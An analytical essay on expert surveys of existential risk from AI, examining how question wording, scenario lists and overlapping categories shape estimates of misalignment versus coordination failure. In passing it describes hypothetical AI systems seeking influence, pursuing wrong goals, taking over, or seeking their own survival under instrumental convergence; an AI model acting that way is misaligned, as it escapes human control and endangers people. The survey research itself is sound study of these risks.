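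The respondents' median for any existential catastrophe from AI was about 10%, and Alexander concluded that most people in the field give about a 10% chance to unaligned AI causing human extinction. But the 10% also includes war, misuse, and futures in which people survive in a much worse state than they could have. If about half of it belongs to the three misalignment scenarios, the figure for misaligned AI is nearer 5%, which is even further below Bensinger's median of 30%. The calculation is rough, because multiplying two medians doesn't give the median of the products.

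Alexander also reports an estimate of about 25% if nobody makes a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe. A "directed effort" could mean technical research, treaties or both, so this estimate doesn't help separate technical failure from coordination failure.

### How much of this is coordination failure?

Clarke and colleagues did not ask how much of the risk comes from bad coordination, so anyone who wants that number has to decide which scenarios count and add up their shares. The results below use the means.

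| Scenarios counted as coordination failure | Sum of the means |
|---|---|
| War | 15–18% |
| War and misuse | 30–36% |
| War, misuse, and both scenarios with many AI systems | 60–72% |

Counting only war is the strictest of the three. Two states that fight a ruinous war would usually both have preferred some settlement they could trust. Adding misuse is common when people contrast "technical" with "human" problems, but it is harder to justify if coordination failure means that actors could not jointly choose a safer course, because terrorists who release a pathogen intend to do so. In some cases, though, governments would have made the attack possible by failing to agree on controls for dangerous models.

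Adding the measurable-goals and influence-seeking scenarios roughly doubles the total, and there are good arguments for and against adding them. In both of Christiano's stories, companies and governments keep handing important work to AI systems whose goals are slightly or badly wrong. Some people would surely notice and object. Competition is the obvious explanation for why nobody stops, since a company that held back would lose to one that didn't. But competition would do much less harm if researchers knew how to train AI systems to pursue what people really want, because companies would then be racing to deploy good systems.

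An analyst who attributes the dominant-AI scenario to the race to build the first superintelligent system could count it as a coordination failure too. The "coordination share" in this survey depends far more on how the analyst sorts the scenarios than on the respondents' answers. Two analysts could report 15% and 70% from the same data without either making an arithmetic error.

Even the 30–36% for war and misuse depends on how it is calculated. Subtracting the mean total for the three misalignment scenarios (49%) and the mean for "other" (25%) from 100% leaves only 26% for war and misuse together. The two results differ because the six means don't add up to exactly 100%.

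Outsiders have to work with the averages because the survey team promised respondents that only its three members would see the raw data. With the individual answers, an analyst could at least calculate how each respondent's total changes under each sorting, as the spreadsheet from Bensinger's survey makes possible for his two questions.

### Did the list produce the even averages?

An equal split among the six scenarios would give each 16.7%, which is in the middle of the range of means for the named scenarios. This is suspicious, because people tend to divide probability too evenly among listed options.

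Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, call this *partition dependence*, meaning that the probability someone gives an event depends on how the list divides up the possibilities. They suggest that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Someone asked to divide 100% between "war" and "everything else" would start at 50% for war. With five other options on the list, the same person would start at about 17% and would probably give a lower final answer.

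*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* contains a model in which a judged probability is a mixture of a person's real support for an event and a prior belief that treats all the events alike. For a list of six options, a simple version is

judged share = w × 16.7% + (1 − w) × real belief

where w is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. At w = 0 the list has no effect, and at w = 1 everyone answers 16.7% to everything.

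In this model, no answer can be lower than w × 16.7%, because a real belief can't be below zero. 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, so their w was at most 0.3. If w was 0.3 for everyone, mean answers between 15% and 18% correspond to real beliefs averaging between about 14% and 19%. Average beliefs would still have been nearly equal across the scenarios, so partition dependence does not explain much of the evenness. The better explanation is that different respondents favoured different scenarios.

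The same model can be used to estimate how a different list of scenarios would have changed the results. If Clarke and colleagues had merged the three misalignment scenarios into one, there would have been four options with equal shares of 25%. With w at 0.3, the mean total for misalignment would then have dropped from 49% to about 42%, and war and misuse would have gained 2.5 points each. These changes are small next to the difference of 30 points or more that comes from moving Christiano's scenarios between the technical and coordination categories.

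The model is crude, and the remaining 23% of respondents may have been drawn more strongly toward equal shares. Other evidence on how strongly the effect applies to people like these is mixed. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found weaker partition dependence among people with more relevant experience, but they studied choices and the division of money, not probabilities. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of an earlier experiment, supports the effect but finds it more dependent on context than expected. The AI researchers had relevant experience, but they rated their confidence very low, and people who feel they know nothing have little reason to move away from equal shares.

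Respondents gave the three misalignment scenarios a median total of 50%. Clarke and colleagues took this as a sign that concern about misaligned AI was still prevalent but far from the only worry. That is probably true, but the figure deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because a respondent with no opinion who split probability evenly among the six scenarios would have given the same total.

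### Overlapping scenarios and AI that nobody built

The shares make sense only if each catastrophe belongs to one scenario, so Clarke and colleagues added rules to separate the scenarios. The measurable-goals scenario excludes cases where either of the other misalignment scenarios also occurs, and the misuse scenario excludes misuse in a war that would not have happened without AI. But the rules don't cover every case. A war might be the shock that leads influence-seeking AI systems to turn on their owners, and some respondents would classify that as a war and others as a takeover.

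The survey team considered this issue when it tested drafts on about ten people, watching them answer and listening to their complaints. Several times the team made a change that one tester had asked for, and the next tester asked for the opposite. This kept happening over whether the scenarios should exclude one another. Some respondents then complained about overlap in the final version. Clarke and colleagues accept this as a limitation and advise treating the results with caution.

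The survey counted an existential catastrophe as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this definition seems to include a case in which nobody has built AGI by 2050, a nuclear war ruins the future that year, and an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear. They guessed that most respondents had not thought of them, though at least one respondent had and remembered being unsure what to do.

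A respondent who did include the case would have trouble classifying it. The war scenario requires that developments in AI made the catastrophe possible, but here the problem is that AI did not develop far enough. The case seems to belong under "other", which had the highest mean of all, at 25%. The "other" scenarios described in the comments varied, and at least a few were variations on the three misalignment scenarios, so the 25% can't simply be assigned to either technical or coordination failure.

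Another reader objected to combining the risks of too much AI and too little AI in one question, since the first calls for stopping AI research and the second for funding it. Clarke and colleagues answered that humanity could avoid both by making different decisions about AI, and that they wanted to know what respondents thought had gone wrong, if something did, rather than what people should do. This is a fair defence, but it means a funder can't set priorities from the results alone.

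The team did not commit to a method of analysis in advance, which makes it easier to find patterns that are due to chance. In hindsight, they would also have asked more open questions, such as what respondents would expect the main causes to have been if an AI catastrophe had occurred. Precise probabilities are of limited use when respondents have different ideas of what they are estimating, and the survey team may never discover this difference.

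### Riché's argument for cooperation work

In a March 2023 comment on the survey by Clarke and colleagues, Maxime Riché tried to infer priorities from the results anyway. He matched each scenario with the kind of work that would make it less likely, such as alignment research or work on cooperation. He wrote that the survey, taken at face value, implied that cooperation was only half as important as the hard version of the alignment problem. By importance he meant the size of the problem, not how many people already work on it or how easy it is to make progress. That twofold difference is small given that the community had focused mostly on misaligned AI.

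Clarke doubted that one could draw such conclusions, because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and no kind of work corresponds to just one scenario. He expected, for instance, that some kinds of cooperation would make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. He also thought it more useful to compare specific plans than whole fields.

Riché disagreed, replying that if respondents are very uncertain, this is a reason to spread resources over several kinds of work, and a reason to ignore the survey only if better information exists elsewhere. He thought the three misalignment scenarios overlapped fairly little with war and misuse. He granted that a more precise model would help, but said that comparing whole fields takes much less work than comparing plans. He mainly wanted to know whether alignment, governance, cooperation and the prevention of misuse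 were all within a factor of ten of each other in importance.

Riché has the stronger argument about uncertainty. Clarke's point about cooperation is also correct, but it strengthens the case for cooperation. Suppose the total risk is 10%, with 5 percentage points from misaligned AI and 3.3 from war and misuse. If cooperation only addresses war and misuse, it deals with the smaller problem. But if a third of the misalignment catastrophes would not have happened without a race, cooperation could also prevent those, which account for 1.7 points. It would then address about 5 points of risk, as much as misaligned AI contributes in total. The comparison between cooperation and alignment research depends heavily on the one-third figure, which is invented, and the survey has no data from which to estimate the real one.

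### Rating the parts of a scenario separately

Later researchers tried to avoid making respondents divide 100% among scenarios. The 2025 survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* was designed partly to measure how convincing experts find various threat models, or accounts of how AI could cause disaster. An expert can find several convincing at once.

A more radical approach is to break scenarios into components and rate each one separately. In a comment on the results published by Clarke and colleagues, one reader described a project that began with a list of "dimensions" on which futures differ, such as the speed at which AI becomes highly capable and the kind of technology behind it. Each dimension had three or four possible conditions, such as fast or slow for speed. Experts would rate the likelihood and impact of each condition, and software would then group the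 possible combinations into scenarios. *AI Alternative Futures* is a rating sheet that probably comes from the same project. The project seems to have led to the later study by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, who also rated components separately.

This suits cases like the company that skips its four-month safety test. If the dimensions included how fiercely developers compete and how hard alignment is, a respondent could rate both fierce competition and hard alignment as likely without having to decide which caused the catastrophe. But separate ratings don't show how often the conditions occur together. If a respondent gives 50% to fierce competition and 50% to a failure of alignment, the probability of both could be anything from 0% to 50%. Asking about every combination is impractical, because twelve dimensions with four conditions each produce nearly 17 million combinations.

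## How wording changes the answers of machine-learning researchers

Most machine-learning researchers do not study AI risk, and they have usually thought less about what would cause a catastrophe than the specialists whom Bensinger and Clarke surveyed. Surveys of them matter here because they are large and included experiments with wording. If a survey team gives two versions of a question to randomly chosen groups, and the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be responsible. Wording is not necessarily the reason Bensinger's results differ from Clarke's, because their surveys also reached different people.

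AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times since 2016. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes the second round, which went to recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and received 738 replies. For the third round, in 2023, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, and her team wrote to authors at six leading conferences and journals and received 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares these two rounds, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in 2025. The fourth round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts released the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

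In the 2023 round, only 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI. Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests that many AI experts don't know the basic concepts. Of its 111 respondents, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Someone who hasn't heard of this idea may still have a sensible view of whether people will be able to control advanced AI, but they are probably forming that view as they read the question, which gives the wording more influence.

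### Extinction from AI and extinction from losing control of AI

The AI Impacts team asked respondents how likely a given cause was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause was "future AI advances" in the *broad question* and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the *control question*. A third version, new in 2023, added "within the next 100 years" to the broad question. The team randomly assigned each respondent only one version.

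| Question | Year | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad question | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| Broad question | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Control question | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| Control question | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Broad question, next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The control question seems to describe a narrower event than the broad question. If people lose control of an advanced AI system and it kills everyone, advances in AI have caused human extinction. The broad question covers that case and others, such as a war fought with AI-designed weapons that do exactly what their owners want. A person who answered 5% to the broad question and 10% to the control question would therefore be contradicting themselves, because an event can't be less likely than one of the ways it could happen.

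No respondent did this, because none saw both questions. The two groups differed only by chance and by what they read. In 2022 the groups were small, and chance could fairly easily have produced the gap between their means. In 2023 the gap was 3.2 points, about 2.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between such groups). Chance would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, so the wording very probably raised the answers.

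The medians make the effect of wording look much bigger than it was. In 2023, 47% of people who got the broad question answered 10% or higher, compared with 51% of those who got the control question. Because people answer in round numbers, this gap of about four percentage points was enough to make the median 5% in the first group and 10% in the second.

One possible reason for the shift is that people often find a specific story more believable than a more general claim that the story implies, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The phrase "human inability to control" describes what would go wrong, which "future AI advances" leaves open. Some respondents may also have taken the inability for granted and estimated how bad the consequences would be. One reader suspected a similar misreading behind the highest answers in Bensinger's survey. Others may have pictured more powerful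 machines when they read "advanced AI systems" than when they read "AI advances", which could mean next year's products.

The two events may also not be nested for every respondent. A respondent might say that human failure would cause the catastrophe in the control question and that advances in AI would be only a background condition. In that case, a higher answer to the control question would not be a mistake. The survey has no follow-up question that would distinguish these explanations.

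Conjecture's staff each answered both questions in a very similar pair, and they gave the broader event the higher probability. They also knew far more about the subject than most conference authors, so the comparison is imperfect, but most people would probably notice the overlap if they saw the two questions side by side.

Subtracting the narrower answer from the broader one should give the probability of a catastrophe from AI that people still control. The result is about 12 percentage points for the Conjecture averages but minus 3 for the 2023 conference authors. A probability can't be negative, so the risk can't be divided up this way for the 2023 group.

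The mean answer to the 100-year version was 14.4%, lower than the 16.2% for the same question without a deadline, as it should be. The difference could be due to chance, however. So extra words don't always raise the answers, and a deadline may do less than a named cause to make respondents imagine a scenario.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the December 2024 round, reports a mean of 18.3% and a median of 10% for the broad question. For all three versions together, the mean was 18.2% across 1,489 answers. The article gives no separate figure for the control question, so it doesn't show whether the gap between the wordings persisted. The median for the broad question had doubled in a year, but across the three versions the share of answers at 10% or higher rose only from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024.

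### Larger effects in the same surveys

Nearly all the 2023 respondents also answered a more general question. They had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

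The mean probability given to "extremely bad" was 9%, but the same people gave means between 14% and 19% when answering one of three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. If anything, the general question should get higher answers, because it assumes the kind of machine that many extinction scenarios require. The difference fits partition dependence, the tendency of answers to move towards an equal split among the options, which is 50% for a question about one event and 20% for a list of five outcomes.

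Two similar questions about dates also produced very different forecasts. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why they were 69 years apart. One possible reason they give is that respondents had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before answering the question about all occupations. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 round.

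The most extreme example is a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite as a warning. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. They gave much lower estimates after seeing example odds for other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher estimates, so a few examples are less likely to bring their answers down to almost zero.

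Some changes in wording had no visible effect. In 2023 the team asked respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and for half of them it added research on bias to the examples of such research. The two groups gave almost the same answers. So it would be wrong to dismiss every result as a product of its phrasing, but other changes in wording can shift answers by much more than the three-point difference between two causes of extinction.

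### Which scenarios worry researchers

Another part of the survey asked about concern instead of probability. In 2023, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The options were "no concern", "a little concern", "substantial concern" and "extreme concern".

Two scenarios were about misaligned AI. In one, a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe because its goals were not set right. In the other, AI systems gain so much power that people have less say in decisions. Two more scenarios were about people using AI to do harm. In one, dangerous groups use it to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. In the other, authoritarian rulers use it to control their populations.

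In 2023, 73% of respondents thought the scenario about dangerous groups deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same of the scenario about authoritarian rulers. In 2024 both figures were between 69% and 72%, according to Portfolio, while the figures for the two scenarios about misaligned AI were 46% and 43%. The spread of false information ranked highest in both years, at 86% in 2023 and 83% in 2024.

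These differences are large, and they don't come from comparing separate groups, since each respondent rated the whole list. Still, they don't show that researchers think misuse is more likely than misalignment to cause extinction. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario can be concerning because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, and the ratings don't separate these two reasons. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens is easy to imagine within thirty years, and it deserves concern even if it falls before it does permanent damage. A respondent could rate that scenario as more concerning than misaligned AI and still believe that most of the risk of extinction comes from misaligned AI.

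None of the eleven scenarios is a race between developers or a war between states. The list therefore measures these researchers' worry about coordination failure only indirectly, through scenarios about rulers and dangerous groups that a lack of agreed controls might help.

Two other questions come closer to the division between technical failure and coordination failure, but neither measures it. In the first, respondents chose which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. In 2023, 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster, and in 2024, 34% chose each. Respondents had to assume that a change of speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the usual reason for not slowing down, that rivals won't. The answers therefore show which speed researchers would prefer, but not whether they expect companies to achieve it.

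The second was the question about safety research, which 70% of respondents in 2023 and 72% in 2024 wanted society to prioritize more. The examples of safety research included ways to make models easier for humans to interpret and policy research on how AI could benefit the public. Someone who thought the science was nearly done and only governance was missing could therefore consistently have asked for much more "AI safety research".

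The team did ask about technical difficulty, using a problem described by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which an advanced AI gives you exactly what you ask for and not what you want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today. This is decent evidence that many ordinary machine-learning researchers regard alignment as an unsolved technical problem, but they may still attribute only a small part of the risk to it if they expect someone to solve it in time.

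### The dispute over leading questions

Some researchers objected to the 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. He also objected that respondents had to assume high-level machine intelligence for some questions, when not every researcher expects anyone to build it. He would rather have seen money spent on a careful analysis of each risk.

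The results support part of this. Questions that asked only about extinction or disempowerment got higher answers than the question that listed "extremely bad" alongside four other outcomes, as one would expect if mentioning a disaster by itself makes it seem more likely. The objection about assuming high-level machine intelligence is weaker, because only one of the four questions made that assumption, and it produced the lowest mean, 9%.

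Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invited baseless speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. He is right that the broad question leaves the cause open. If two people both answer 10%, one might be thinking of an AI takeover and the other of a nuclear war, and researchers could not later tell which each person meant. A more specific question would not necessarily have produced lower numbers, though, since the control question was a little more specific and got higher answers.

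Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers believe existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. She did not think this had to displace other questions, because the different concerns are together a reason to be careful. Critics had also pointed to money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk from AI. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. She later wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate its credibility, perhaps partly because the team's first description of the 2022 round was too brief.

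Her team tried to avoid attracting only worried people. It described the subject vaguely in the invitations and, after a trial, offered everyone 50 dollars. In 2023 most of the groups of researchers it compared responded at similar rates. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior researchers would be keener to reply, but junior and senior respondents gave similar probabilities for an extremely bad outcome. Mitchell also complained that the team had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. This is harder to answer, because people who publish there might well have rated the eleven scenarios differently.

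The response rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. The 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Those researchers are the most likely to know how a company behaves when a safety test could delay a launch.

### What researchers mention without a list

A survey can avoid the charge of leading its respondents by not mentioning extinction. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports the results for 3,718 answers.

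| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, in the sense of incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development for profit | 3.2% |
| Speed of development | 1.6% |
| Geopolitics | 0.2% |

Karanam concludes that the survey corrects the media hype about extinction. The survey is good evidence that extinction is not what most AI researchers worry about most, but much weaker evidence about how likely they think extinction is. Someone who gives extinction a 10% probability may worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Portfolio makes a similar point about the apparent conflict with the AI Impacts results. In the 2024 round, 26% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a probability of 25%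 or higher, and even some of them might have written about jobs if asked the UCL team's question.

The 3.4% also leaves out related answers. The table lists alignment and control separately, and Karanam also has categories for advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). The shares in the full table total about 137%, so some answers must have more than one label. Existential risk and alignment together could therefore make up between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers.

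Karanam's team tried automated methods first but found that sorting the answers by hand captured more of their variety. Karanam did most of the sorting and acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories. Some of the published examples could fit more than one category. One respondent worried about "making increasingly high-stakes decisions using AI" without knowing whether it was aligned with our interests. Karanam uses this answer to illustrate alignment and control, but the respondent may have been objecting to the people who deploy an untested system, which would put the answer under application failure. The example for malicious use mentions armed forces and profit-hungry corporations as well as criminals, so it could equally be about war or commercial pressure. Many respondents who mentioned misuse didn't say who would misuse AI or how.

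Only about seven people (0.2%) named geopolitics or international rivalry, though some of the worries about profit, speed and irresponsible deployment could be about competition. Alignment was not a common answer either, so these answers don't show that the researchers worry more about technical failure than coordination failure. They rated harmful use by people above AI with the wrong goals when given the AI Impacts list, and mentioned it more often when given no list. But when asked specifically about extinction, they gave their highest answers to the question about losing control.

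Unlike a questionnaire, an interview lets the researcher ask what a respondent means. In the 17 interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, the interviewer had prepared topics but could follow up on an unclear answer. The interviewees came from the AI safety community, so they can't represent the thousands of conference authors, and one person changing their mind would move any percentage by almost six points. Interviews like these are better for learning which distinctions people draw before someone writes a questionnaire for a larger group. For example, they could show whether people count a skipped safety test as a failure of science or of management.

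## The 2025 expert panel that rated competition and misaligned AI as separate risks

In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks would do by 2030. Competition and misaligned AI were separate entries on the list, so the experts did not have to choose between them. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe at about 17% for each of the two. The same catastrophe could count towards both figures, for example if it followed a skipped safety test, so the equal figures do not show an even split between coordination failure and technical failure.

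### How the panel worked

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, they see the group's ratings and anonymous comments and can revise their answers. This should remove disagreements caused by misread definitions or by arguments that someone hadn't considered. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to a famous colleague. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

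To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people from its own database or on the recommendation of other participants, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Up to 109 others joined the panel through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, for which the team couldn't track a response rate. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Nearly half of the panel worked at universities, and only nine members worked at a frontier AI company.

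Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they said they knew about it. For each of those risks, they spread 100 points over the five levels of harm, once for each of two scenarios. In "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are and add no new safeguards against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to deal with those risks.

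### A low threshold for catastrophe

The catastrophic level covered a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or outcomes such as a total surveillance state or the worldwide collapse of democracy. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, an interactive chart of the results, experts were to use the highest level that applied if a risk could do several kinds of harm. A disaster that caused only financial losses could therefore count as catastrophic.

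A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000. A loss of 100 billion dollars would be slightly under a thousandth of the world's annual output, although the scale's label for this level is "economic collapse". One panel member pointed out that a million software engineers earning 100,000 dollars each would together lose 100 billion dollars in a year of unemployment, and that this could happen in a future that goes well overall.

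At the other extreme, the same level includes permanent global authoritarian rule, which would be an existential catastrophe under most definitions. Saeri and colleagues concede that this may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. An expert who answered 17% could have meant a year of hardship for programmers, permanent authoritarian rule, or a mixture of both.

The panel's percentages are therefore not comparable with answers about extinction. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. They also say their results are within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. This offers little reassurance, because the question they cite uses yet another threshold, which is AI causing 1,000 deaths or 200 billion dollars in losses.

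The ratings also cover only a five-year period, so a researcher who thinks misaligned AI will probably kill everyone around 2040 could rate it low without contradiction. The same researcher might rate competition high because companies are already racing.

### The ratings

Seven of the 24 risks relate most directly to technical failure and coordination failure. The text of Saeri and colleagues' paper gives exact values for some averages and only limits for others, and so does the table. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely the survey measured the panel's average.

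| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Experts claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 80 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| Governance failure | about 14% | 5–10% | 155 |
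| Multi-agent risks | over 5% | 5–10% | 109 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | over 5% | 5–10% | 127 |

Three of these entries are inferred from the reported figures. Saeri and colleagues report that mitigations lowered the figure for AI pursuing its own goals by 8 points to 9%, so it must have started at about 17%. They give a range of 14–17% for competition and governance failure, with competition at the upper end. The 5–10% ranges follow from their statement that, with mitigations, every risk stayed at 5% or above and only five stayed above 10%.

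The last column is an upper limit on how many people rated each risk, since someone could claim expertise and skip the question. If nobody did, the confidence intervals imply that the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the average, was about 20 points for competition, 27 for dangerous capabilities and 29 for power centralisation. With averages near 20% and no answers below zero, spreads this wide mean that a minority gave very high answers and most people were probably below the average.

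Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the catastrophic level. They list misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation among the most disputed risks, and suggest that estimates for these risks are hard to calibrate because historical cases are lacking.

### Why competition ranked so high

Competition was among the five risks the panel rated most severe, but misaligned AI was not. The panel gave the two almost the same probability of ending in catastrophe, though, and the difference is too small to show which one the panel thought more likely to do so.

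The ranking uses a different figure, average severity, which counts all five levels of harm from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic. Suppose experts give one risk a 17% chance of catastrophic harm, 34% of severe, 34% of substantial, 11% of minor and 4% of negligible. Its average severity is 3.49, the actual score for competition. If they give another risk the same 17% for catastrophic harm but 25%, 28%, 18% and 12% for the other levels, from severe down to negligible, its average is 3.17. The second risk ranks much lower, although it is just as likely to be catastrophic.

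Apart from the 17%, those numbers are invented, but something like this must have happened. The panel expected competition to do a lot of harm short of catastrophe, for example when companies release products too early. That is a reasonable belief and gives policymakers a reason to care about competition, but it doesn't show that competition is a bigger source of extreme risk.

The order within the top five means even less because the scores are so close. Competition, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, power centralisation 3.47 and false information 3.44. Different, partly overlapping groups of experts also rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. If this effect is stronger among the 68 specialists on competition than among the 125 on misalignment, it could change the ranking.

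In one question, everyone on the panel chose the three risks that concerned them most from all 24. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, chosen by 27% of experts, and power centralisation ranked second, chosen by 24%. Neither competition nor misaligned AI was in the top five.

### One disaster under four headings

Competition is mainly a *driver*, a condition that makes a disaster more likely, while an AI pursuing its own goals is closer to an *outcome*, the thing that does the damage. The survey's definition of competition covers both, because the unsafe systems that racing developers may release include misaligned ones.

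An expert could classify the catastrophe after the skipped four-month safety test under competition, because the company feared losing its lead. It also fits under governance failure, because no regulator required the test, and under AI pursuing its own goals, because that caused the harm. It fits under dangerous capabilities too, since that category's definition explicitly includes mass harm by misaligned systems.

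Comments from the panel show that some experts counted harmful outcomes under the risk that caused them. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, reasoning that it directly causes racing and unsafe deployment. Another read other people's comments, decided that severe harms could often "be traced back to bad competitive dynamics", such as cutting corners on safety, and changed their ratings for competition. The Delphi method is supposed to clear up confusion between rounds, but here it seems to have led at least one expert to count outcomes under their cause.

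Other experts preferred the opposite rule. One gave lack of transparency a low rating because any harm it led to would be "better captured by follow-on risks". Another called multi-agent risks, which arise when many AI systems interact, more of a catalyst for other dangers than a danger in their own right. Either rule is sensible if everyone uses it, but when some experts count a disaster under its cause and others under its effect, the average rating for competition depends partly on how many of its raters used each rule.

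Saeri and colleagues took their list from an existing catalogue of AI risks, partly because its categories were designed not to overlap. But they also explain that each risk was put into the single most relevant category, and that the categories were not treated as mutually exclusive. This works for sorting descriptions of risks from research papers, but a real disaster could still have a cause in one category and an effect in another.

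The ratings therefore cannot be added together. The chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI or a race would be 17% if every such catastrophe involved both, and 34% if none did. The panel's averages are consistent with any figure in that range. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and those alone add up to at least 180%. Saeri and colleagues say that they did not assess the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that catastrophic outcomes probably tend to occur together.

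Dividing each rating by the total wouldn't produce conditional shares either, and it would make the overlaps harder to see. The shares would also change if the survey team split "competitive dynamics" into competition between companies and competition between states, since experts could then count many of the same disasters under both.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* suggests a better structure because it describes catastrophes as pathways with several stages, so competition can appear early on a path and misaligned AI later. A survey based on this idea would need questions about how likely each step is, given the steps before it.

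Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance of a serious race, and that the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is 20% with a race and 10% without one. The total risk is 18%, of which 16 points come from futures with a race. But preventing the race would lower the risk only to 10%, a reduction of 8 points. This expert could defend either 16% or 8% as the risk from competition, and the panel's question doesn't specify which to give.

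### What pragmatic mitigations reduced

The experts estimated that pragmatic mitigations would lower the chance of catastrophe from competition by more than half, a drop of about 10 points to 7%. They also expected the chance to fall by about 10 points for dangerous capabilities, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, 8 for misaligned AI, and 7 for power centralisation.

These results are some evidence that racing between AI developers can be reduced. One panel member thought there were "very easy things industry can do" about it. For instance, developers could jointly own an insurance company and use it to set minimum standards, check on one another and share safety research. The panel member was less confident about reducing competition between countries.

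But these results don't show that collective remedies work better than technical ones, because the scenario includes efforts of every kind by companies and governments and doesn't separate research from regulation. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that details, such as a share of national income, would anchor people's answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies as a result.

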